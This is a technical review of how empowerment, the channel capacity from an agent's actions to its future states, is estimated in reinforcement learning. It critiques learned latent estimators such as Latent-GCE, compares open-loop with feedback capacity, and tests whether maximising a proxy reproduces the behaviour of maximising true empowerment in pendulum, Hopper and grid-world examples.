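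In the last experiment, a ball of radius 1 could take a short narrow tunnel or a longer route through a wider one. Estimated empowerment was low in corners and tunnels, and a larger empowerment bonus made the agent prefer the wider tunnel. A simple calculation could have provided a check on these values. The ball moves at most 0.5 units per step in each direction, so away from walls its centre can reach a 5 by 5 square in five steps. Walls remove part of this square.

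### What the reference value can show

On the pendulum, Latent-GCE is compared with Salge and colleagues' three-step linearised formula. Both assume a linear channel with Gaussian noise and a limit on average power. When the pendulum's state is observed directly, Latent-GCE also uses the original coordinates, so both methods compute the same function of the same kind of matrix. Their agreement shows that the network learned the matrix well, but it is not independent evidence that the result is close to the true capacity.

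The comparison also disadvantages the decoder methods, which use the simulator's real torque limits and full nonlinear dynamics. A decoder bound could be closer to the true capacity and still look less like the reference.

The two pendulums also differ. The formula describes a point mass on a weightless rod. The researchers used the pendulum from OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments, and that pendulum is a uniform rod. At the same length and angle, gravity gives the uniform rod 1.5 times the angular acceleration of the point mass.

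The landscapes were normalised before plotting and compared by eye, which hides how much empowerment varies across each one. If the formula uses Gym's time step of 0.05 seconds, with P = 1 and unit noise, empowerment varies by only about 0.018 bits across the landscape. On a normalised plot, this looks the same as a range of several bits. A fairer test would use sampled reference values, with the same torque limits, noise and horizon for every method.

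### Is the estimator unbiased?

The paper describes Latent-GCE as an unbiased estimator of empowerment, in contrast to variational bounds. An estimator is unbiased if its average over possible data sets equals the true value. Water-filling computes the capacity exactly for a given matrix, but the matrix is estimated from data, and its errors do not average out in the capacity, so the estimate can still be biased.

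If an action has no effect, the true capacity is zero, but the fitted gain will still differ slightly from zero. Because the estimated capacity depends on the square of the gain, errors in either direction make it positive. If the error in the gain has a standard deviation of 1/√P, the estimate averages 0.38 bits. States where the agent has no control can therefore look better than they are, especially where data are scarce.

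More data would reduce this error but not the errors from nonlinear dynamics or the assumed noise. Latent-GCE's estimate can be too high or too low, whereas a decoder bound is biased only downwards.

### Fixed noise in a space that can stretch

An earlier version of the method, in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel, 2019), sets the noise variance to 1 in every latent direction. The 2021 paper says only that the noise is Gaussian, but its capacity formula contains no noise variance, which amounts to the same assumption. The computed capacity therefore depends on how far apart the encoder places outcomes.

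A robot on a line shows the effect. Its position is x, and each action moves it by the chosen distance. The observation noise has a standard deviation of 1, and P = 15, so the true capacity is ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits everywhere. Now suppose that the encoder leaves negative positions unchanged and multiplies positive ones by 4. Far enough from zero that actions rarely cross it, the values are:

| Position | True capacity | Latent gain | Capacity with unit latent noise |
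|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 2 bits | 1 | 2 bits |
| Positive | 2 bits | 4 | 3.96 bits |

Training does not prevent this. The decoder can reverse the scaling by dividing positive values by 4, so the reconstruction error is zero. If the training data come from a noiseless simulator and the model includes the missing constant term, the prediction error is also zero on both sides. Yet empowerment appears almost twice as high on one side.

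The stretching can also reverse a real difference in capacity. If the floor on the negative side is smoother, so that each action moves the robot 1.5 times as far there, the true capacity is 2.56 bits on that side and 2 bits on the positive side. The estimate from the encoder is still 3.96 bits on the positive side, which incorrectly puts that side first.

The scale of the whole latent space can drift too. If all latent states shrink by a factor of 10 and the decoder compensates, any remaining squared prediction error shrinks by a factor of 100, so the printed training objective rewards shrinking. In the robot example, this shrinkage would reduce the computed empowerment from 2 bits to 0.10. Shrinking also has the same effect as lowering P, so when states have several channels, it can reverse which of two states has the higher empowerment. This can happen, for example, when one state has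 singular values of 3 and 0.5 and the other has 2 and 2.

The action encoder causes a similar problem. The power limit applies to the latent actions, so halving them and doubling G leaves the predictions unchanged but quadruples the effective power. On Hopper, the encoder also compresses 64 actions for each of three motors, or 192 numbers, into 32. The power limit on these 32 numbers need not correspond to any limit on the motors.

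Because its noise is fixed, Latent-GCE also misses differences in predictability. If two states have the same gain but the outcome is ten times as noisy in one of them, it gives both the same value. Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) add in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* that such an estimate cannot drive exploration. If the noise were learned, an agent could raise its estimated empowerment by learning to predict its surroundings better.

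### Which constraints would help

Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel had noticed the shrinking. Their 2019 objective adds the penalties

|1 − |z|²/d_z| and |1 − |b|²/d_b|,

where d_z and d_b are the numbers of latent state and action coordinates. They wanted empowerment values to be comparable between training runs and even between environments. The objective printed in 2021 does not contain these penalties.

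The penalties fix the overall scale but allow local stretching. An encoder could place a pendulum's angles on a circle whose radius satisfies the first penalty exactly, but spread the upper half of the angles over 90% of the circle. This would stretch the upper half nine times as much as the lower half, which can raise the upper half's empowerment by up to 3.2 bits relative to the lower half's. The upright position would then score higher even without gravity.

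As a side effect, the second penalty pushes every latent action sequence, including the one that does nothing, towards the same length. The latent power then no longer measures how strongly the agent acts.

Researchers who plan with learned models have met a more extreme form of the shrinking problem. *SJEPA* (2026) proves that a model trained only to predict its own latent states can reach zero error by mapping every observation to one point. The reconstruction term in Latent-GCE prevents this complete collapse. *Predictive Coding for Locally-Linear Control* (2020) adds noise of fixed variance to the encoded next state, so spreading the states further apart improves its training objective. *Temporal Predictive Coding For Model-Based Planning In Latent Space* (2021) also fixes the noise variance for this reason. These methods prevent collapse but don't make the local scale the same everywhere.

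*LiND-JEPA* (2026) splits the latent space into one part with linear dynamics and one with nonlinear dynamics. In the linear part, it penalises coordinates that vary too little or correlate with each other. The stretched encoder for the robot could satisfy the variance penalty, because that penalty depends on the spread over all the data.

In the nonlinear part, LiND-JEPA pushes the latent states towards a standard Gaussian distribution. Applied to empowerment, this could itself cause stretching. In one dimension, an encoder that keeps positions in order and produces such a distribution must stretch position x by the factor

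p(x) / φ(z),

where p is the density of the data and φ is the Gaussian density. Suppose an agent spends 90% of its time in one of two equally large rooms, spread evenly within each. At the midpoint of the busy room, the encoder stretches distances 2.3 times as much as at the midpoint of the other, which can add up to 1.2 bits. An agent seeking empowerment would then visit the busy room more often, which would raise the room's estimate further.

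A constraint that preserves distances would prevent local stretching. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) includes a term that keeps distances similar in the original and latent spaces. If the match were exact, constant noise in one space would correspond to constant noise in the other. The constraint works well for positions and speeds whose noise is known, but less well for images, because two images of a small ball on a plain background differ by the same amount whether the ball has moved one diameter or ten.

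A more general solution is to transform the noise along with the state. If J is the matrix of the encoder's derivatives and the sensor noise has variance σ², the latent noise has a covariance of about σ²JJᵀ. In the robot example, the encoder multiplies both the gain and the noise by 4, so their ratio, and therefore the capacity, stays the same. Alternatively, one can estimate the noise in each state from the prediction errors. This would also capture real randomness in the environment, but in a noiseless simulator it would measure only the model's errors.

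### Later learned channels

Latent-GCE uses the same encoder for start and end states. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that agents trained with the variational bound need different information about the two. They need to know only which futures are available from a start state, and only what can be inferred from an end state about the policy that led there. For example, suppose a door is randomly locked or open, and an agent can reach the spot next to it in the same way in both cases. Being next to the locked door and being next to the open door are equivalent as end states, but as start states they offer different amounts of control. In the paper's experiments, forcing both representations to be equal lowered the mutual information between skills and outcomes.

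Bastankhah and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, these representations can ignore features that the agent cannot influence, such as the colour of a wall. The reconstruction term in Latent-GCE instead requires the latent state to keep whatever is visible in the image.

*Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2024) replaces the mutual information between skills and states with an objective that requires only a model of latent states rather than a full simulator. The method learned about as many skills as the leading algorithm that receives a model of the environment, including in settings with images and very random outcomes. Counting distinguishable skills is a more concrete test than judging how an empowerment landscape looks. But the count measures effective empowerment, and two methods with similar counts can still rank states differently.

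Garg and colleagues' method for recorded data also assumes fixed Gaussian noise in a learned space, with a variance of 128 in each of 256 coordinates. But in this method, the distance between two latent points determines the predicted probability of getting from one to the other. If the encoder stretched one region, these predictions would change and the training error would rise. The latent scale is therefore less arbitrary than in Latent-GCE, but the method still assumes that all predicted futures have the same Gaussian shape.

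Garg and colleagues estimated empowerment along recorded trajectories, and the estimate fell when a robot arm lifted a block. They attribute the fall to the gripper having to stay closed. But lifting the block also lets the arm move it to new places, so the true capacity could have risen. Without a reference value for the capacity, it is hard to judge whether the estimate is right.

Chung and colleagues suggest that empowerment in higher-dimensional systems may need estimators that don't assume a linear Gaussian channel, perhaps based on diffusion models. Such estimators could represent outcome distributions with several peaks or sharp edges, which a single gain matrix cannot, but they would still need a stated noise level.

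## Actions fixed in advance and actions that react

In the definition of empowerment used so far, the agent chooses its whole action sequence at the start. A real agent observes what happens along the way and can react. Letting the agent react changes the capacity and can change which states rank higher, so a proxy can be accurate for only one of the two capacities.

Suppose the final state is a single number and the agent has one action A of power 1. In state X, a disturbance D with variance 100 occurs first, and the agent observes it. The agent then acts, and noise Z with variance 1 is added at the end, so the final state is D + A + Z. In state Y, the only noise has variance 3, and the agent observes nothing before it acts.

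When the action is fixed in advance, the disturbance D in X adds to the noise, and the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + 1/101). If the agent observes D, it can subtract D from the final state, which leaves a capacity of ½ log₂(1 + 1/1).

| State | Open-loop capacity | Capacity with the disturbance observed |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.007 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Y | 0.21 bits | 0.21 bits |

Y has about 29 times the open-loop capacity of X, but X has more than twice the capacity of Y once the observation counts.

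Observing the disturbance can help the agent in two ways, which Capdepuy (2010) distinguishes in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*. The agent can separate the effect of its action from that of the disturbance, and it can choose an action that suits the disturbance. In X, the first advantage accounts for the whole 0.5 bits. It also accounts for the whole gain in Capdepuy's simplest example, where the outcome is 1 if the action differs from a hidden random bit and 0 otherwise. Knowing the hidden bit raises the capacity from 0 bits to 1 bit.

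If only the final state counts, the agent in X has to react. It cannot cancel a disturbance ten times as large as its own action, but it can adapt its action to it. To send a number u between 0 and √12, the agent takes the smallest action A that makes D/2 + A equal to u plus a multiple of √12. This action is practically uniform over a range of √12, so its power is 1. A receiver halves the final state and takes the remainder after division by √12. This recovers u, up to a multiple of √12, with an error of (Z − A)/2, whose variance is ½. The scheme transmits at least ½ log₂(12/(πe)), or 0.245 bits, so X still ranks above Y.

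### Directed information

Over several steps, the mutual information between all actions and all observations is the wrong measure for an agent that reacts. Suppose an agent watches a coin flip and repeats the result as its next action. Actions and observations then share 1 bit, although the agent has influenced nothing. Tatikonda and Mitter, in *The Capacity of Channels with Feedback*, use directed information instead, a quantity that James Massey introduced in 1990:

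I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁,…,Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁,…,Oᵢ₋₁).

At each step i, directed information measures how much the actions so far reveal about the newest observation beyond what the earlier observations already revealed. In the coin example it is zero, because the action comes after the flip. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) restates Massey's conservation law, which says that the total mutual information is the directed information from actions to observations plus the directed information from earlier observations to later actions. If the agent fixes its actions in advance, the second term is zero, so directed and mutual information are equal.

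Feedback capacity is the largest directed information an agent can achieve when it can choose each action based on the past. Kim (2007), in *A Coding Theorem for a Class of Stationary Channels with Feedback*, proves for that class that this maximum, averaged per step over the long run, is the highest rate at which a sender with feedback can communicate reliably.

Directed information also makes the optimisation smaller. Tatikonda and Mitter show that one can optimise the probabilities of the next action after each history, instead of treating every complete rule for reacting as a single input and maximising the ordinary mutual information. With four actions, five possible observations and three steps, there are 421 histories, compared with 4³¹ rules, or about 5 × 10¹⁸.

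This can still be difficult. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, note that directed information is very hard to optimise directly in Markov decision processes, and that researchers use recursions over state values instead. If the agent observes the full state and the next state depends only on the current state and action, an undiscounted recursion gives the exact maximum:

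Vₙ(s) = max over p(a|s) of [I(A;S′|s) + E Vₙ₋₁(S′)], with V₀ = 0.

The computation grows only in proportion to the horizon. However, this recursion measures influence on the whole path of states, while ordinary empowerment counts only the final state. The three-state world from the Blahut-Arimoto example shows the difference over two steps:

| What the agent chooses | What counts as the outcome | State 1 | State 2 |
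|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed sequence | final state | 1.118 bits | 1 bit |
| Reactions | final state | 1.131 bits | 1 bit |
| Reactions | whole path | 1.577 bits | 1.585 bits |

Reacting helps a little in state 1. The best fixed sequence for reaching state 2 succeeds 80% of the time, while an agent that first tries to stay and then chooses its second action based on where it is succeeds 82% of the time. From state 2, the agent can avoid the trap, enter it at the first step, or enter it at the second. The final state shows only whether the agent is in the trap, but the path also shows when it entered, and this extra information is enough to reverse the ranking of the two states. A comparison with "closed-loop empowerment" therefore has to specify whether the outcome is the final state or the path, as well as whether the agent can react.

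### Process empowerment

Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, let the agent react but count only the final state as the outcome. Their quantity is

max I(S_final; all earlier observations and actions | s),

where the maximum is over policies that choose each action from the history so far. Without noise, the actions determine the observations, and process empowerment equals open-loop empowerment.

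Tiomkin and colleagues' algorithm, Alternating Blahut-Arimoto, keeps a separate policy for each time step and repeats two updates. First it computes the probability of each history of observations and actions given the final state. Then it adjusts every policy to favour actions that keep the future controllable and make it possible to infer the past from the final state. The algorithm can update the policies in parallel. They treat only discrete worlds and leave continuous ones to future work.

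Their first test is a grid in which a three-step bridge over water connects a narrow strip to a large open area. With probability α, wind moves the agent to a random neighbouring cell instead of the one it chose, and an agent that falls into the water loses all control. At α = 0.3, open-loop empowerment falls from the narrow strip towards the middle of the bridge before rising again, so an agent that always moves towards higher open-loop empowerment never crosses. Process empowerment rises all the way across. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) had already shown a similar reversal, with higher open-loop empowerment in a narrow corridor than in an open square where an agent that reacted to its observations could move safely.

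In the other two tests, the agent has a position and a velocity, and its actions change only the velocity. A built-in controller, designed for a simpler version of the task, shares control with a rule that climbs the empowerment landscape over a three-step horizon:

| Test | Built-in controller | Open-loop empowerment | Process empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway with a horseshoe-shaped obstacle | pushes to the right and gets stuck in the obstacle | avoids the obstacle without noise, fails from α = 0.2 | still avoids it with noise |
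| Racetrack | steers around the track but pushes off it at some points | almost completely fails at α = 0.25 | still keeps the agent on the track |

A designer first solves the task without noise and then adds empowerment, which keeps the agent in places where it has enough control to continue. Tiomkin and colleagues call this effect "empowerment cushioning". This is promising, but the evidence consists of example paths and average landscapes and includes no success rates over repeated runs.

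Process empowerment is also unsuitable as a reference value for control, because its input includes the earlier observations and it therefore counts randomness that the agent merely watched. If the motor in state X breaks, the agent has no influence, but the observed disturbance still predicts the final state, and process empowerment is ½ log₂ 101, or 3.33 bits. With a working motor, the maximum is 3.47 bits, which the agent reaches by pushing in the same direction as the disturbance, making the final state more variable. Similarly, on an open grid at α = 1, where the wind determines every move, two-step process empowerment is still 1 bit.

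Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their quantity includes process noise. They describe an alternative that would let the agent react but measure only the effect of its actions, and explain that they chose their version because a convergent algorithm exists for it. Without a comparison of the two, it is unclear how much of the difference in the experiments comes from reacting and how much from counting the noise.

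### Capacity and the ability to reach goals

A person may care less about how many outcomes they can produce than about whether they can produce the ones they want. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compare these two kinds of power for a person whom a robot assists. The person has one of N possible goals, which the robot does not know. The comparison uses three measures:

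- Individual power is log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, where C(g) is the probability that the person would attain goal g if they pursued it, and ζ is at least 1. C(g) can also include a discount for delay.
- Goal revelation is the mutual information between the person's goal and the path of states. It measures how well an observer could infer the goal from what happens.
- Empowerment is the feedback capacity from the person's actions to the whole path.

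The main theorem puts them in a chain:

B ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information of the person's actual behaviour ≤ empowerment.

B is a lower bound on empowerment that rises with individual power. The proof has three steps. First, if the goals exclude one another, an observer can guess the person's goal by checking which one the path fulfils. If the person usually succeeds, the guess is usually right, so by Fano's inequality the path must carry at least a certain amount of information about the goal. Second, the goal affects the path only through the person's actions, so the path cannot reveal more about the goal than the actions transmit. Third, empowerment is the maximum that can be transmitted over all candidate behaviours, including the person's actual behaviour, so it is at least as large as the amount the person's actions transmit.

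High attainability therefore requires high capacity. If the person can attain all N goals with certainty, empowerment is at least log₂ N bits. With four equally likely goals and only 1 bit of empowerment, the theorem limits the average success rate to about 81%. A low estimate of capacity proves that the person cannot reliably attain every goal if the estimate is exact or an upper bound, but not if it is a decoder's lower bound.

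The implication fails in the other direction. In one example, four rooms are the possible goals, and there is also a board of seven switches that no goal involves. The person has three steps, and the robot decides whether the rooms or the switches respond:

| The robot enables | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Goals attained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Rooms | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

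A robot that maximises the person's empowerment would choose the switches. It would do so even if only the final state counted, rather than the whole path, because the person can produce 64 switch patterns (6 bits) but can end in only five places (2.32 bits).

Revelation does not imply attainment either. Suppose a person pursues one of two goals and attains it 90% of the time. If someone swaps the two controls and the person keeps using them as before, the success rate falls to zero. Goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can still infer the goal. Capacity also stays the same, but this is easier to defend, since a person who noticed the swap could use the other control.

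Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also measured rank agreement in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. Every state had eight actions and five possible outcomes, and each outcome was a goal. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two measures order alike minus the share they order differently.

| Pair of measures | Kendall's τ | Pairs in different order | Same best state |
|---|---|---|---|
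| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.751 | about 12% | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and B | 0.619 | about 19% | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and B | 0.581 | about 21% | – |

Chance alone would produce the same best state among 50 only 2% of the time, so the agreement is substantial. On average, the state with the highest revelation ranked at the 98th percentile for empowerment. These environments favour agreement because they contain no irrelevant switches or swapped controls, but agreement still fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew. The horizon was a single step, so the simulation does not test the effect of feedback.

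### Which capacity the proxies estimate

Salge and colleagues noted in 2013 that most empowerment calculations were open-loop, and this is still true of most proxies in continuous control. Sampled Blahut-Arimoto, linearised capacity and Mohamed and Rezende's decoder all evaluate complete action sequences. Reachable volume and the variance of final states are also open-loop when random actions generate the trajectories, because those actions do not respond to events. Latent-GCE, which learns a gain matrix in latent coordinates, also targets open-loop empowerment.

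However, its training data can come from a policy that reacts, which mixes the two directions of influence. Suppose the recorded policy in state X opposes every disturbance D with the action A = −D/10. The true gain is 1, but regressing the final state on the action gives −9, because large positive disturbances coincide with negative actions. With unit noise, the computed capacity is 3.18 bits, while the open-loop value is 0.007 bits. This error does not arise in a deterministic simulator such as Gym's pendulum, which has no disturbance to react to.

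Skill-learning methods differ because a skill is a policy that responds to the current state. When the decoder infers the skill from the final state, these methods give a lower bound on the capacity when actions can react to the state. The two-critic estimator for assistance falls between fixed and reactive actions, because its input is only the person's current action and the person's usual reactions afterwards are part of the channel.

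The distinction disappears if the agent takes only one action and observes nothing before taking it. It also disappears, for the final state, if noise enters only at the end, because the agent then has nothing to react to. Noise entered only at the end in the pendulum calculations that compared the sampled and linear methods, so an open-loop reference value was appropriate there, however noisy the final observation.

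Small disturbances along the way matter little over short horizons. If D in state X had a variance of 0.1 instead of 100, observing it would raise the capacity by only 0.03 bits. If a random push has a 1% chance of occurring at each step, the chance of at least one push is about 5% over five steps but 63% over a hundred. Unstable dynamics make disturbances matter sooner. Near the top of a one-metre pendulum, a deviation in the unstable direction grows about fivefold in half a second and about 520-fold in two seconds, so an early gust that hardly affects the open-loop capacity over half a second can largely determine it over two seconds.

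## Whether maximising a proxy produces the same behaviour

Researchers mostly use empowerment to guide an agent, so the agent's behaviour matters most. A proxy can produce the same behaviour as the true capacity even if its values are wrong, or different behaviour even if it ranks every state correctly, depending on how the controller uses the values.

### Averages over chance and time

Suppose one control policy takes an agent to a state with 2 bits of empowerment for certain. Another takes it to a state with 0 bits or to one with 3.9 bits, with equal chance. Now let the proxy be the number of distinguishable outcomes, 2^C. It ranks any two states correctly, because it rises with C, but it ranks these two policies in the wrong order:

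| Reward | Certain state | Gamble | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity, C | 2 | 1.95 | certain state |
| Number of outcomes, 2^C | 4 | 7.96 | gamble |
| Signal-to-noise ratio, 2^(2C) − 1 | 15 | 111 | gamble |

The last row applies to a single Gaussian channel, where the variance of the outcomes is proportional to the signal-to-noise ratio. An agent that maximises expected variance, like Du and colleagues' assistants, can therefore take risks that an agent maximising capacity would avoid. Maximising reachable volume has the same effect, since the volume is proportional to 2^C when the noise is small. The logarithm of the volume, which Daubt and Redder used, differs from the capacity only by a constant in that limit.

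A proxy with a ceiling makes an agent too cautious. An equal chance of 1 or 6 bits has a higher average capacity, 3.5 bits, than a certain 3 bits. But InfoNCE with eight candidates ranks the certain state higher, at 2.25 bits against an average of 1.90 for the gamble, because it compresses 6 bits to 2.89.

Replacing empowerment, C, with an increasing function of it can change which policy is best, even in a deterministic environment. Suppose an agent is in a room where every state has 4 bits of empowerment. A room with 5 bits lies beyond a corridor that takes three steps to cross and has 1 bit at each step. If the reward is C and the discount factor is 0.9, the discounted return is 40 for staying and 39.2 for crossing, so the agent stays. If the reward is 2^C, the return is 160 for staying and 239 for crossing, so it leaves.

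### Which errors are harmless

If nothing is known about the environment, the only transformation of capacity C guaranteed to preserve behaviour is kC + m, with k positive. Suppose three states have capacities a < b < c, and the odds of a gamble between the outer two are set so that its expected capacity is b. An agent maximising expected capacity is then indifferent between the gamble and the middle state. If an agent maximising the expected proxy prefers one of them, a slight change in the odds makes the capacity maximiser prefer the other without changing the proxy maximiser's preference. For the two agents to always behave alike, the proxy maximiser must also be indifferent, so the proxy's values at the three states, plotted against capacity, lie on a straight line. The same argument applies to any three states.

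In a known environment, a few more differences are harmless. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, with finitely many states and actions, two reward functions give the same ranking of policies if and only if one can be turned into the other by combining three changes. The first is multiplication by a positive number. The second redistributes reward among the possible next states without changing its expected value. The third, potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step, where Φ is any function of the state. The added terms cancel from one step to the next and leave only −Φ(s₀), which is the same for all policies.

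Empowerment and its proxies depend only on the current state, so the last two changes are possible only in limited cases. The added term must have the same expected value whichever action the agent takes. For example, an error that depends only on the weather does not affect behaviour if the agent cannot change the weather, but an error that depends on where the agent goes generally does.

The constant m can also change which policy the agent prefers if episodes can end. Suppose one policy spends 100 steps at 2 bits, and another spends 10 steps at 3 bits and then crashes, which ends the episode. Without discounting, their returns are 200 and 30. With the proxy C − 4, the returns are −200 and −10, so the agent prefers to crash. Log-volumes can also be negative if the unit of volume is large. A designer can avoid this problem by treating the crash as a permanent state with zero capacity, which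 then also receives −4 at every step.

When a designer adds an empowerment proxy to a task reward, even multiplying the proxy by a constant matters, because doubling the proxy has the same effect as doubling its weight. In *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, Catenacci Volpi and Polani use a constraint instead of a weighted sum, maximising the mutual information only over distributions of action sequences whose expected return is above a chosen threshold. The units of capacity then don't affect which distribution is best. They tested the method in grid worlds with discrete actions.

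The average difference between a proxy and the capacity is a poor guide to behaviour. Skalse and Abate point out that two reward functions can be arbitrarily close in Euclidean distance and rank policies in opposite orders, or arbitrarily far apart and rank them identically. The paper uses a distance called STARC, which first removes shaping and redistribution and rescales both functions to length 1. This distance is zero exactly when the two functions rank policies the same way. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers another measure, which compares how two rewards rank distributions of trajectories. Either measure could be used to test proxies in worlds small enough to compute the capacity exactly.

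If the proxy is within d of the capacity in every state, each policy's average proxy value per step is within d of its average empowerment. The policy that maximises the proxy therefore has an average empowerment at most 2d below the maximum. It can still behave quite differently from the policy that maximises empowerment, since very different policies can have nearly equal averages.

### Controllers that compare only the next states

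A proxy can produce the same behaviour in a greedy controller without ranking all states correctly, because the controller compares only the few states it can reach next. The controller of Jung and colleagues chose among five torques every 0.2 seconds, so a 20-second run involved 100 choices. Each choice compared the chosen state with at most four others, giving at most 400 comparisons. A landscape of 100 by 100 states contains about 50 million pairs, so a proxy could rank most of them wrongly and still produce the same run.

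However, the relevant states are close together, so their capacities may differ very little. Errors that vary slowly across the state space mostly cancel when comparing neighbouring states, but sampling noise does not.

If the next state is uncertain, a greedy controller that averages empowerment over the possible next states faces the same gamble as before. When their agent learned its own model, Jung and colleagues instead computed empowerment only at the mean predicted state, and they report that this did not change their results. This approximation would be poor if a small disturbance determined whether the robot ended up free or trapped.

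Greedy control also fails in a way that a better proxy cannot fix. In the corridor example, it never leaves the first room, even when the discount factor is high enough to make crossing worthwhile. Jung and colleagues suggest that their controllers succeeded because the local slope in smooth systems often points towards the best states, even from far away. They leave open which properties of a system guarantee this.

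### Probing and acting with one distribution

In October 2026, Chung and colleagues combined empowerment with model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans several steps ahead and carries out only the first. Let ū be a planned action sequence and G(s,ū) the gain matrix along the path it produces. The source distribution is a Gaussian centred on ū, and the plan's empowerment is

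E(s,ū) = max over Σ of ½ ln det(GΣGᵀ + N),

where Σ is the covariance of the actions around the plan and N is that of the observation noise. The controller works as follows:

1. Vary the current plan at random to obtain many candidates.
2. Simulate each candidate, compute its gain matrix and find E by water-filling.
3. Score each candidate by βE plus a task reward, and update the plan.
4. Carry out the plan's first action, shift the plan forward by one step, and repeat.

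This requires only first derivatives of the dynamics, whereas following the slope of empowerment requires second derivatives.

Optimising the plan changes the quantity the controller estimates. The true capacity C(s) maximises over every source distribution, whatever its mean, so it depends only on the state. E(s,ū) measures how much information small deviations from one particular plan ū could carry. The two agree in a linear system, because shifting the mean moves all outcomes equally, but they can differ in a nonlinear system, where the plan can change the gain.

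Suppose the outcome is the square of a single action plus noise of variance 1, and the power limit P is 1. Around a planned action of 0, the gain and the linearised capacity are both 0. Around 3, the gain is 6 and the linearised capacity is 2.60 bits, and around 30 the capacity is 5.91 bits. But the power limit here applies only to deviations from the planned action. With a mean of 3, the average squared action is 10, so the 2.60 bits are for an agent with more power than P = 1 allows.

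Changing the point of linearisation can also bring the estimate closer to the true capacity. For the robot 10 cm from a box, linearising around zero gives 0 bits, while linearising around a planned push of 1 metre gives 6.64 bits. The true capacity lies between 5.2 and 6.64 bits.

Chung and colleagues tested the controller on three systems that start hanging down. The task reward was 1 for each moment within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of upright, and 0 otherwise. For the double pendulum, both links had to be upright. In the table, the first number is the success rate with empowerment alone and the second is the rate with both terms:

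| Way of updating the plan | Pendulum | Pole on a cart | Double pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shooting | 50%, 95% | 22%, 79% | 0%, 0% |
| Predictive sampling | 49%, 78% | 81%, 100% | 0%, 86% |
| Cross-entropy method | 59%, 100% | 76%, 99% | 3%, 46% |
| Path integral control | 23%, 93% | 24%, 60% | 0%, 0% |

These rates are the share of time spent near upright after the initial swing-up, averaged over 10 random seeds, not the share of runs that succeeded. The task reward alone failed on every system because random plans almost never reached the top. Adding empowerment helped in most cases, but in two of the double-pendulum results the combination and empowerment alone both have a rate of zero, which contradicts the paper's statement that the combination always does better.

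The combined controller does not need the proxy to be very accurate. Its empowerment weight β was 0.0001, so a difference of 10 nats in empowerment counted for 0.001, while one moment near upright counted for 1. Empowerment therefore determined which plan was chosen only when no plan reached the top. Any other quantity that drew the pendulum upwards might have helped as much, but the experiment did not test one.

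Behaviour also depends strongly on the optimiser. In the table, results for the same objective on the cart range from 22% to 81%. A failure to balance is therefore weak evidence against a proxy unless the planner is known to find good plans.

Chung and colleagues found the method very sensitive to its settings, especially the horizon. Longer horizons did not steadily improve the results, and there is no reason to expect them to, because a longer horizon changes the true empowerment, worsens the linear approximation and gives the planner more actions to search over. The method also needed many parallel simulations, more than planning with a well-designed task reward often needs.

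### A crouch and a standing posture

Zhao and colleagues trained a policy for a hopping robot with Latent-GCE's learned estimate of empowerment, and described the result as a standing posture. Chung and colleagues were later surprised that their hopping robot, guided by empowerment alone, settled in a crouch instead of standing straight.

The two postures may be more alike than they sound. Zhao and colleagues reported a torso height of about 1, and the OpenAI Gym Hopper they used starts with its torso at 1.25, so their robot probably also bent its joints.

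If the postures differ, at least one controller did not reach the state of highest capacity under the other's settings. This does not make either estimate wrong, because each of the controllers' design choices can change which posture has the highest value. Latent-GCE looked 64 steps ahead, used learned coordinates with their own power limit, and trained a policy that discounted later rewards heavily. The planner used the simulator's derivatives and linearised around its own plan. Either controller could also have stopped at a local maximum.

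One could compare the two postures directly by computing a reference capacity for each with the same horizon, noise and torque limits. Trying every sequence of 64 separate actions is impossible, but one could give each of the three motors three torque levels and hold each combination for 32 steps. That makes 27² = 729 sequences, few enough for the sampled Blahut-Arimoto method. The result would be only a lower bound for the full range of actions, but it would show whether the difference between the postures is large or negligible.

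### Upright balancing as a test

Zhao and colleagues explicitly used upright balancing to judge an estimator's quality. Earlier work had found that agents maximising empowerment settle at unstable equilibria, so they expected agents maximising a plausible estimate to do the same. If the true capacity is highest in the upright position, a good proxy combined with a good controller should balance there.

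Passing a behavioural test is evidence that a proxy is accurate only to the extent that inaccurate proxies fail it. If nine in ten accurate proxies pass and six in ten inaccurate ones do, a pass multiplies the odds that a proxy is accurate by only 1.5. Many inaccurate proxies probably do pass. In the one-step pendulum experiment of Karl and colleagues, the agent balanced even though the true capacity was the same at the top and at the bottom. A reward for height alone would also pass this test.

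An objective almost opposite to empowerment can also keep a robot upright. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) rewards an agent for reaching familiar states. The reward at each step is log p(s), where p is a distribution fitted to the states the agent has already visited in the episode. The agent therefore seeks a narrow, predictable range of states, whereas empowerment requires a variety of reachable ones. A simulated humanoid trained this way learned to avoid falling, including next to a cliff and under random pushes, because staying up was the most predictable thing it could do in those situations.

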